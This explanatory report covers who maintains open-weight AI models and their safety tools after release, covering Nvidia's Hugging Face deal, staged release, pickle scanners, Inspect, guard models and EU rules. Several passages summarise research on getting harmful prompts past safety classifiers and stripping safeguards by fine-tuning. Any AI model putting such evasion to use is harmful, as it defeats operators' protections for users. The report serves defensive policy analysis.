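In early September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulatory approval, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

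SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's last funding round. Nvidia's acquisition would buy them out, so rival chip makers would no longer share ownership of the hub.

US Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a Reuters story with two unnamed sources. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍) reports that the department is also reviewing Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for managing supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too, so its conduct there may help show whether it keeps such promises.

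Nvidia has made four main promises about Hugging Face. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks them, traces three to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator: the platform will stay open, people will keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and the platform will support other companies' chips. The fourth, that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use the platform, isn't in the filing, but Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, included it in his announcement on the company's website, so it is more than a personal remark.

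Users can do little to enforce these promises. Regulators and shareholders may act if a company misleads investors in a filing, but the filing isn't a contract with people who publish or download models. Nvidia could intend to keep the promises now and still change its policy in three years. If a competition authority approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia kept the promises, the authority could punish Nvidia for breaking them.

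Huang's resignation on 11 November showed how far confidence in the promises depended on him. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy, because Huang had been a leading defender of open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by restating his commitment to open-source AI. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he resumed the job on 1 December.

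Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep the hub neutral. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* argued that neutrality would keep developers on the platform. Another thought Nvidia wanted cheaper models and more competition between model makers, because more of the industry's profit would then go to chipmakers.

Nvidia could still gain an advantage without excluding anyone. An analyst told Axios that the hub's data would show Nvidia which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press noticed. In *Nvidia buys Hugging Face*, Techzine expects Nvidia to use this data to guide its products, and to look for ways to recover the purchase price, which was about 86 times Hugging Face's reported annual revenue.

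The same interests could make Nvidia slow to withdraw a dangerous model that was popular and helped sell a lot of chips. Nvidia has told investors that government restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models could hurt its business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Taken literally, Nvidia's promise that people can keep downloading the models they choose would rule out withdrawing any model. Nvidia surely doesn't mean that it will host illegal files, but it hasn't explained how it would treat a legal model that independent testers considered too dangerous.

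### One holder or several

If only one developer can withdraw a model, that developer may be absent when a fault appears, as the leader of FindBugs was when colleagues needed a new release. Whoever can withdraw a model may also be wrong to do so. When Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, its partner Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling it a leak of intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed but left the model up, and Stability AI then dropped the request. If Hugging Face had removed the model automatically, a mistaken complaint would have blocked a legitimate release.

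In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu, angry about a dispute over a package's name, deleted more than 250 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. One of them, left-pad, had only 11 lines of code, but thousands of projects failed to build without it. npm restored left-pad within hours and later restricted the removal of packages that others depend on.

Spreading the power among several organisations would reduce these risks, but could delay a withdrawal. Users download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b roughly 100,000 times a day. If five organisations took a week to agree on withdrawing such a model, users would download it about 700,000 more times. Many of those would be repeat or automatic downloads, but one person with a copy is enough to put it back online. And if all five had to agree, any one with a commercial interest in the model could block the decision.

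A hub can reverse an unjustified two-day pause, but nobody can reverse the downloads that happen while a committee debates. This is a reason to let any one of several trusted organisations pause new downloads briefly, but require a majority to make the removal permanent. The hub could still serve operators who request the exact version that was paused, as PyPI does, so that a mistaken pause wouldn't shut down their services. If the danger were severe, it might have to cut them off too.

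### Releasing a model in stages

Because nobody can reliably withdraw published weights, a developer can postpone publishing them while more people test the model, an approach called staged release. OpenAI used a version of it in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four increasingly large models over nine months while it watched for misuse.

The Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026 because of concerns about dangerous uses. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, which let them send requests to the model without receiving its weights. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

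| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can do about a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled testing | Selected partners | End the tests and retrain the model |
| API | Customers, through the developer's servers | Block users, restore an older version or shut the model down |
| Published weights | Anyone | Publish a correction, warn users and ask hubs to remove copies |

During the first two stages, Z.AI had the same control over GLM-5.3 that OpenAI had when it reversed its faulty GPT-4o update. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers use this period to test what a skilled attacker could do after removing the safeguards by fine-tuning. They also recommend a stricter standard than for a closed model, because the developer can't add controls or take the model back after release. If a released model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, they leave the response to "the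 ecosystem", meaning mainly hubs and the companies that run or adapt the model.

Staged release depends on good decisions at the end of each stage. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model, probably GLM-5.3, and found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee adds that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

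Either the earlier tests missed this ability, or Z.AI knew about it and decided that the benefits of release outweighed the danger. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but they don't say what the partners found, and three of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI. The staged release may still have helped if the partners used the time to fix weaknesses in their own systems. Keeping GLM-5.3 behind an API for longer would have given Z.AI more time to find problems, but people who needed to run it on their own machines would have had to wait.

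## Safety software: where open-source reforms fit best

Z.AI gave up most of its control over GLM-5.3 when it published the weights. The software people use to test such a model, check its files and filter its answers is easier to maintain, because much of it is ordinary open-source code.

An evaluation suite tests a model and scores the results. A file scanner looks for malicious code in a downloaded model before anyone opens it, while a safer file format cannot store such code. Guard models screen the inputs or outputs of another model. Some companies offer the same screening as a service and run it on their own servers, so users never have a copy of the classifier.

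| Tool | What it consists of | What happens if its maintainer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| picklescan, a file scanner | Code | Copies keep working but miss new attacks until someone forks the project |
| safetensors, a file format | A short specification and code | Existing files still open, but new features stop |
| Inspect, an evaluation framework | Code | Tests break as models and other software change, until someone forks the project |
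| gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model | Weights | Copies keep working but catch less and less of the new misuse |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | A service that Google runs | Everyone loses it on the same day |

### Checking model files

Many models still come in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads it, so a downloaded model could steal the passwords of whoever opens it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) notes that most file formats for machine-learning models continue to use pickle.

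picklescan reads a pickle file without loading it and reports calls to suspicious functions. DepScope's *picklescan* lists one maintainer and 17,506 downloads a week in March 2026. The code is in that person's own GitHub account, and the package page names no sponsor. Outsiders do contribute, but by 2024 only six people had ever proposed a change.

According to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, picklescan's maintainer can publish a version through an automatic process on GitHub or upload it by hand. Version 1.0.4 did not use Trusted Publishing, which lets PyPI confirm that a package came from the project's own automatic process. The XZ Utils attacker reached users through a package that differed from the public code, though nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with picklescan. A newer scanner, which PyPI lists as *Standalone pickle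 security scanner extracted from ModelAudit*, uses Trusted Publishing and adds signed statements of origin.

A scanner needs constant updates because people keep finding ways to hide code from it. In January 2026, Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* listed 12 high-severity flaws in the version from 26 August 2025 and none in the newly released version 1.0.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* later described a critical flaw in every version before 1.0.1, including 1.0.0.

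The maintainer kept up with this work, publishing 14 versions in under seven months. The newest version listed on piwheels' *picklescan* page is dated 2 March 2026. If nothing has followed, that is a long pause for a security scanner, though it could mean nobody has reported another serious flaw.

picklescan's licence allows anyone to fork it, and there are alternatives. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, can allow only functions on an approved list and block everything else. Such a list goes out of date more safely than a list of dangerous functions, because Fickling will block an attack that uses a function nobody has considered. The price is that it may also block some harmless models.

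The safetensors format removes most of the need for a scanner. A safetensors file contains a description of the model's tables of numbers, then the numbers themselves, and no instructions to run. Hugging Face created the format in 2022, and it is now the default on the company's hub. But the format protects only the weights, and a release can still include code in other files, such as the Python file with Kimi K3's formatting rules.

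In April 2026, Hugging Face gave safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, repository and governance, and that anyone can read the rules for becoming a maintainer. Two Hugging Face employees, Luc Georges and Daniël de Kok, still lead the daily work.

This transfer came five months before Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia won't be able to take over the name or close the repository, but it could stop paying Georges and de Kok. The project plans to load weights directly onto chips from Nvidia, AMD and others, so chip makers other than Nvidia may have a reason to help, as they did with PyTorch after it left Meta. Even if all work stopped, existing files would remain readable, and the format is simple enough for another programmer to write new software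 for it.

### Inspect and its library of tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect in May 2024. Researchers use it to write a test once, run it on different models and keep detailed records of the results. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* quotes a member of the research group METR calling Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. A serious fault in Inspect could therefore affect several assessments that look independent.

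More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. AISI, which has a budget of £66 million a year, is the main sponsor, but some of the work depends on much less secure funding. On Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, an outside developer who had written features for Inspect asked for another $10,000 to cover the next month.

A separate team looks after Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 ready-made tests that run on Inspect. The library's users include AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2025, AISI paid the non-profit Arcadia Impact to maintain it. That September, the team reported in a funding request on Manifund that it had asked AISI for the equivalent of three full-time staff and would get 1.2. That would cover about two-thirds of the programming time needed to answer most requests within a few days.

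Organisations that test the world's most powerful models were relying on the project, but it had trouble paying for two more staff. Its team asked donors for $50,000 and got it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 but argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions.

Neglected tests can give misleading results without visibly failing. The funding request describes an update to a Hugging Face library that stopped some tests from running, while other changes can alter how a test works without anyone noticing. If the altered test underestimates a dangerous ability, a developer may publish weights that it would otherwise have held back.

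By September 2026, another London non-profit had taken over. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), it accepts code only from approved contributors, while anyone else can report a problem and send in records of the failed test. People who write new tests now keep the code themselves and add an entry to a public register. This saves the maintainers a lot of work, but Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes quality checks on these outside tests as "fairly minimal". Users have to decide for themselves how far to trust each one.

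### What two bus factors miss

The bus factor for Inspect and safetensors can be estimated from public records. The full method identifies who wrote each file. A rougher version counts the fewest people who together made more than half of the contributions. The figures below come from the *inspect-ai* and safetensors pages on Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects statistics on open-source projects.

| | Inspect, around September 2025 | safetensors, June 2026 |
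|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 1,613 proposed changes | 422 commits |
| Most active person | J.J. Allaire, 655 (41%) | Nicolas Patry, 243 (58%) |
| Second most active | "dragonstyle", 345 (21%) | Luc Georges, 31 (7%) |
| Rough bus factor | 2 | 1 |

Allaire's total combines two accounts that appear to be the same person's. Counting them separately still gives a bus factor of two.

The bus factor for safetensors is misleading because it depends on Patry, who wrote most of the early code but is not one of the two maintainers who now lead the project. In the year to June 2026, 22 contributors made 83 commits, and the busiest made about 36% of them, so the bus factor for that year alone is at least two. De Kok is one of the two current leads, but he has made only seven commits in total, so his departure would barely change either figure.

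The figure for Inspect counts old contributions the same wherever their author now works. Allaire created Inspect and led it at AISI, but by June 2026 was a founder of a separate organisation, Meridian Labs. The figure also doesn't show who can publish a release. Two people had publishing rights for Inspect on PyPI in 2025, and the repository contained an automatic publishing process that others may have been able to start.

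A bus factor also doesn't show whether anyone would pay for a replacement. Ecosyste.ms' *fickling* lists 117 commits, about 62% of them by one person, so Fickling has a bus factor of one by the same rough count. Trail of Bits can assign another engineer to Fickling, but picklescan's users would have to find a volunteer.

### Guard models go out of date

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. An operator gives the model a written policy, such as a description of what counts as harassment, and it judges each message against that policy. The licence allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially, but only OpenAI can publish an official version on its Hugging Face page. OpenAI calls the release a preview and has not committed to regular updates. Meta is in the same position with Llama Guard. Its decision to keep the weights of Muse Spark private is a reason not to count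 on future versions of Llama Guard.

The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard and write its documentation. ROOST began in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. It runs a community around open guard models from several publishers. In 2026, ROOST added PolicyLM-1.7B from the company Musubi and published a guide to choosing between guard models.

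ROOST can't do for gpt-oss-safeguard what the Linux Foundation does for safetensors, because OpenAI keeps the official page and the training data. The written policies are easier to share. OpenAI published a set of policies on teenagers' safety through ROOST for others to adapt and translate. People can review and correct a policy as they would source code, and an operator can use it with another guard model if OpenAI loses interest, though the new model may interpret it differently.

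A policy alone isn't enough, because the model still has to recognise what the policy describes. People invent new insults and code words, or find new ways to phrase a harmful request. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that abuse of one group can increase while the overall mix of messages hardly changes. It proposes updating a classifier with examples chosen from the areas where the classifier seems to be failing, instead of retraining on everything or on a random sample.

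Operators may not notice that a guard model is getting worse. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that if a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, it gives no error message. Somebody has to check its answers by hand, which may take days or weeks. Leong tested an automatic warning that compares the classifier's latest scores with a sample from normal use:

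D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_normal(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. Suppose 90% of scores were at or below 0.5 in normal use, but only 55% of the last 100 are. The gap at 0.5 is then 35 percentage points. The monitor finds the largest such gap across all scores and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

In simulations with four classifiers, including Llama Guard, the monitor detected 87% of the changes. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 messages on average. Most of the new messages were harmful and the normal ones were not, which makes this result less impressive. The monitor was detecting a change in what people sent, which may or may not mean the classifier had become less accurate. False alarms became more than five times as common with varied traffic, unless Leong first recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

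Some classifiers read a language model's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself, so an update to that model can also break the classifier. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns that even a very small update can do this silently, and recommends retraining the classifier after every update.

Retraining a small guard model costs much less than training a general-purpose one, so a university or non-profit could plausibly afford it. Recent examples of misuse are harder to get. OpenAI doesn't see the messages that other companies check with their own copies of gpt-oss-safeguard, so a new maintainer would need those companies' cooperation as well as the weights. The companies may be unwilling or legally unable to share the messages.

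### The closure of Perspective

In 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that scored how toxic a comment was. Jigsaw trained the model and decided when to change it, and Google paid for the service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media used it to moderate comments. Tech Brew (2023) reported that developers later also used it to protect generative AI models.

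Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and there is "less demand for a standalone tool". Users have never had a copy of the model, so they cannot fork it.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied the service. Some used it to remove toxic text from training data, and others used it to judge the finished models. The service's errors could therefore affect both a model and the test of that model.

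Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The new scores altered a ranking of 37 language models. Retraining was justified because abusive language changes, but researchers needed the old version to compare their results over time. With downloadable weights, a website can install the latest classifier while a researcher keeps using the old one.

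Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so that people can at least compare future classifiers with it. They also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions given to the people who labelled the training data. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service would again leave users dependent on one company, which can change the underlying model at any time.

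Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the cost of a successor, so that if one leaves, maintenance slows down but the service continues. They point out that Meta gave Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. But they don't estimate what a replacement for Perspective would cost, and they acknowledge that research grants usually end long before the need for maintenance does. Google could solve part of the problem quite cheaply by releasing the final weights, though somebody would still have to pay for new training data.

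### Users who switch the tools off

Casper and colleagues call external safeguards such as guard models valuable but "trivial" for users of open weights to disable, and they don't count output filters among the safeguards specific to open-weight models. On this view, better maintenance of these tools protects only people who choose to use them. Adding a second maintainer to Llama Guard, for example, wouldn't stop a criminal who runs a copy of GLM-5.3 without it.

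The objection is correct about that criminal, but it applies only when the person who controls the tool is also the one it is meant to stop. With picklescan and safetensors, the attacker uploads the malicious file and the potential victim chooses the scanner or format. Developers can run Inspect before a release, when they can still decide to keep the weights private. A bank that offers customers a chatbot can put a guard model on its own servers, where a hostile customer can't remove it.

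That customer can still try to fool the guard model. Leong used an automated attack to find 49 harmful prompts that one classifier scored as safe, and Llama Guard flagged 37 of them. Operators therefore have some reason to run guard models from two publishers, which would also help if one publisher stopped updating its model. But in a separate experiment on two related classifiers, an attacker with access to the weights of both got 11 of 20 prompts past them. Publishing a guard model's weights keeps it available if the publisher leaves, but also helps attackers develop attacks against it.

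Accidents are the other main reason to maintain these tools. Tse and colleagues give the example of ordinary fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards. Rerunning the Inspect Evals tests afterwards could reveal the damage. A separate guard model would keep working, because fine-tuning the main model does not change the guard's weights.

Most companies that deploy a model presumably want to avoid accidental harm, so good free tools could prevent a lot of it. But companies have to install the tools and keep them up to date, and a small company may do neither. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the harm from open-weight models is accidental.

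Deliberate misuse is common. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For the most severe dangers, such as biological weapons, one capable person could do more damage than thousands of careless companies. If that person has a copy of the weights and the chips to run them, even a perfectly maintained guard model won't help. Removing dangerous material from the training data might help, and so might withholding the weights.

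## Dividing maintenance duties among developers, hubs and users

Only the developer can filter a model's training data or withhold its weights, and only before release. After release, the hub controls the main download page, the makers of derivatives control the copies many people run, and each operator decides when to update. Several proposals divide responsibility among these groups, but they deal much more with preventing misuse than with repairing models.

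### Four roles after release

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and campaign groups. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) divides responsibility among model providers, who train the original model; model adapters, who fine-tune it; hosting services, which make it available; and application developers, who build it into products. In this scheme, Moonshot AI is a provider, Unsloth is an adapter and Hugging Face is a host.

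Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, assigned 15 safety measures to these groups after a workshop with GitHub. Five of the measures deal with problems that appear after release:

| Task | Groups in the lead | Groups in support |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse and collect feedback | Providers, application developers | Adapters, hosts |
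| Run channels for reporting incidents | Providers, hosts, application developers | Adapters |
| Penalise users who break the rules | Hosts, application developers | None |
| Decide when to withdraw a model or end support | Providers, hosts | Adapters |
| Publish figures on use and violations | Providers, hosts, application developers | None |

Adapters lead none of these tasks, although some, such as lmstudio-community, now supply many of the copies people use. Srikumar and colleagues expected that adapters might need closer attention as their part of the industry matured. A bigger gap is that none of the 15 measures covers issuing corrected weights or maintaining a model after its provider has gone.

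Dividing duties works well against some kinds of misuse. To limit sexual images made without consent, a provider can screen its training data, someone who adapts the model can add filters, a host can remove models built to make such images, and an application developer can let people report them. Each measure does some good even if the other groups do nothing. But a repair to a base model reaches the user of a compressed derivative only if everyone in between passes it on.

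### Who acts when a released model becomes unacceptable?

In the framework from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues argue that publishing weights moves the capacity for oversight and mitigation from the developer to people downstream. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models openly, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones.

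If a model turns out to be red after release, the framework suggests access checks by hubs, techniques for tracing derivatives, and shared systems for early warning and incident response. Adapters, hosts and operators would each need their own internal procedures. But the framework doesn't name anyone to lead the response, and it leaves open who is responsible for harmful modifications. In an emergency, each group could reasonably wait for another to act.

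Hubs and those who adapt a model gain responsibility for it without gaining the means to rebuild it, so the claim that control moves downstream is also only partly right.

### What model cards leave out

A model card, the description on a model's page, seems a natural place to state who will maintain the model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that cards can inform people but can't allocate responsibility between developers and users. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

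Three-quarters of the models had some safety information. The researchers looked for it largely by keyword search, so a vague warning could count. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, which suggests that demand from users won't produce better model cards.

Chae and colleagues propose three layers that support each other:

- The card would say which models and synthetic data influenced the model, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and how it failed in tests.
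- A standard acceptable use policy would say what users may not do.
- A licence written for AI models would include that policy and give it legal force.

The layers can currently contradict each other. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, and most Qwen models have an Apache licence that leaves little room for extra restrictions. A new licence might not resolve this, because copyright may not protect model weights. The researchers acknowledge that developers may report selectively and that violations are hard to detect, and they suggest outside audits and penalties imposed by hubs.

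Their proposal would clarify users' obligations, but it would not oblige a developer to fix anything. A card could easily include a maintenance contact and an end date for support, and a licence or separate contract could make those promises binding.

### The EU's one-third rule

European law assigns some responsibility to people who modify models. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. This rule comes from the guidelines, although Tse and colleagues attribute it to the EU's Code of Practice.

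The test of whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is hard to apply, so the European Commission (2025) offers an indicator. Anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token gives:

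6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations

The threshold is a third of that, or 9 × 10²³.

| Job | Calculations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% |
| Further training on 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | 20% |
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²³ | 100% |

Even the trillion-token job, which would cost roughly $250,000 at the chip price DeepSeek assumed, falls well short of the threshold. The threshold rises with the size of the original training run because the same amount of new data takes more computation on a larger model.

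If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original training used and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The trillion-token job would use more than five times that amount. The same work could therefore make someone a provider only because the original developer did not disclose its computation figures.

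The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to danger, because people can remove a model's safeguards with fine-tuning far below the European Commission's one-third threshold. The Commission calls this threshold indicative, so a small but dangerous modification might still meet the underlying test. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as the condition for becoming a provider and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

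A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original was a model "with systemic risk", the modifier must also notify the Commission and manage the new version's risks. This class normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

### What the original developer still owes

The original developer remains a provider after release. It must keep its documentation up to date, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties continue when the developer releases a corrected checkpoint, because the checkpoint counts as part of the same model.

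Developers of open-source models that meet the Commission's strict conditions don't have to keep the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. A licence that requires large businesses to obtain a separate agreement, as Kimi K3's does, would probably not qualify. Nor would a model that people could use only after buying support, though the guidelines seem to allow optional paid support.

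None of this gives users a general right to a repair. The duty to reduce systemic risk might require a correction in a severe case, but not for a broken chat template or a legal model that invents court decisions. It is also unclear when the duty ends, because the Commission says a model's lifecycle includes its use, and someone may still be using a copy in twenty years.

According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report providers that neglect their duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. The office has also started to use its powers, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. A complaint can put pressure on Alibaba, but it won't help much against a hobbyist whose derivative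 is far below the one-third threshold.

### Five arrangements in three emergencies

Open-source practice suggests more specific commitments, which can be tested against three emergencies. In the first, the lead team resigns but the company continues, as happened with Qwen. In the second, the company stops releasing models and abandons the old ones. In the third, someone finds a serious fault in a popular derivative whose maker doesn't answer messages.

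| Arrangement | Where the idea comes from | The team resigns | The company stops | A derivative is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published continuity plan | Tried in software; AI proposals include emergency plans | Speeds up the handover | Helps if it transfers accounts and keys | No help |
| Second maintainer with computing power | Inferred from software; the EU code covers resources inside a company | Keeps corrections coming | Can adjust the model but probably not rebuild it | Can publish a repaired copy elsewhere |
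| Training materials in escrow | Inferred from software contracts | Little help | Makes a rebuild possible if someone pays | Helps only if the fault began in the base model |
| Shared fault register | Tried in software; AI proposals include shared warnings | Keeps a record of known faults | Keeps warnings available | Helps most |
| Support period with an end date | Tried in software; AI proposals include rules for ending support | Commits the company to finding replacements | Gives users time to move | Covers only the base model |

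A continuity plan is the cheapest option. It would state which roles can use the hub account and signing keys, where the company keeps its training materials, and who receives the accounts if work stops. It would need to be more specific than the Linux kernel's plan, because an AI company has fewer qualified successors. Tse and colleagues cite proposals for emergency plans at AI developers, but those plans might not cover the loss of staff.

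One named successor may not be enough, since Lin Junyang's successor at Qwen reportedly resigned within months. The public version of a plan should probably list roles rather than names, since attackers could use a list of everyone with publishing rights to choose targets.

A second maintainer would be an outside body, such as a university or cloud company, with the developer's permission to publish official corrections. Microsoft, for example, had enough chips to retrain DeepSeek-R1 but no authority over DeepSeek's page. If a model's post-training cost as little as DeepSeek-V3's did, $100,000 would pay for a correction and several failed attempts. Hardly any sponsor would set aside enough money for a full rebuild.

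The nearest official requirement applies inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a commitment in the EU's voluntary code for developers of models with systemic risk. Signatories must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This helps when one manager leaves, but all four responsibilities can still lapse if the company closes.

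An outside maintainer is also one more target for an attacker, as XZ Utils showed. The developer could require signatures from both organisations for a normal release and let the second maintainer publish alone only after the developer has been silent for, say, 30 days. The two should practise with a minor correction once a year. Otherwise, they may discover in an emergency that a password or a piece of training code no longer works.

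Software contracts often include escrow, in which a neutral company holds a program's source code and gives it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. For a model, the deposit would need to include the data, training code, settings and notes on failed runs. Storage is cheap, since 15 trillion tokens of text take up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Checking that the deposit is complete is harder. An escrow agent can test source code by compiling it, but could probably afford only a small trial run with the training materials.

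The parties would argue most over the conditions for opening the deposit. A bankrupt company has little left to protect, but one that has switched to closed models still uses its data and methods to compete, so it would be unlikely to agree to give them to rivals just because it had stopped publishing weights. A realistic contract might allow the deposit to be opened only after bankruptcy, or after the company had left a serious fault uncorrected for a stated time.

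A leak could be harmful because the materials might include personal information, text that the developer has no right to pass on, and dangerous documents that it filtered out before training. Depositing only the data that remained after filtering would reduce the risk from those documents. The agent could also encrypt the deposit and divide the key so that any three of five holders could open it together. But nobody can recall leaked data, so some developers would be right to refuse to make a deposit.

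A fault register would help most with derivative models. Software has Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of numbered security flaws. An entry for a model would need the hashes of the affected files, the name of the base model, a test that reproduces the fault, and any known correction. Srikumar and colleagues recommend contributing to the AI Incident Database, but that database records harmful events, not faulty files. The shared early-warning systems that Tse and colleagues suggest are closer to a fault register.

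Suppose a medical version of Qwen recommends dangerous doses and its maker has disappeared. The hub could use a register entry to put a warning on the model's page, and publishers of compressed copies could check whether theirs came from the same weights, though they might not do so without a prompt. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 48.8% of people who publish models called disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model, but only 25% of those who use models in software did. The hub should therefore match faults to pages automatically, which requires reasonably complete records of parent models.

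A register can help attackers too. Security researchers often give a software maintainer about 90 days to correct a flaw before they publish it, but many copies of an open-weight model will still be vulnerable after any deadline. For dangerous faults, the register could announce that a problem exists and share the exact prompts only with trusted maintainers. The register would also need several funders. CVE almost lost its funding in April 2025, when officials extended an expiring US government contract only at the last moment.

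With a **support period**, users know how long the developer will fix a model. Python's developers publish the date when each version will stop receiving security fixes, about five years after its release. Manufacturers have similar duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Srikumar and colleagues recommend clear criteria for ending support for a model, which could include a date.

Such a promise is much easier to check than a general commitment to openness, like the one Alibaba's chief executive made in March. If he had promised to correct serious faults in Qwen 3.5 until February 2028, users would know what to expect and when to plan a replacement. They would still need a contract to enforce the promise, and even a contract may be worth little if the company goes bankrupt.

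### Volunteers, small developers and rival governments

Volunteers may worry that publishing a correction will make them liable for whatever the model does next. The one-third rule protects almost all of them from a provider's duties under the AI Act. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A paid second maintainer, or a volunteer working on a model with a restrictive licence, may not qualify for that exemption. Developers could offer to cover the legal costs of maintainers they appoint. Anyone who used escrowed materials to rebuild a general-purpose model and publish it in the EU would normally become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

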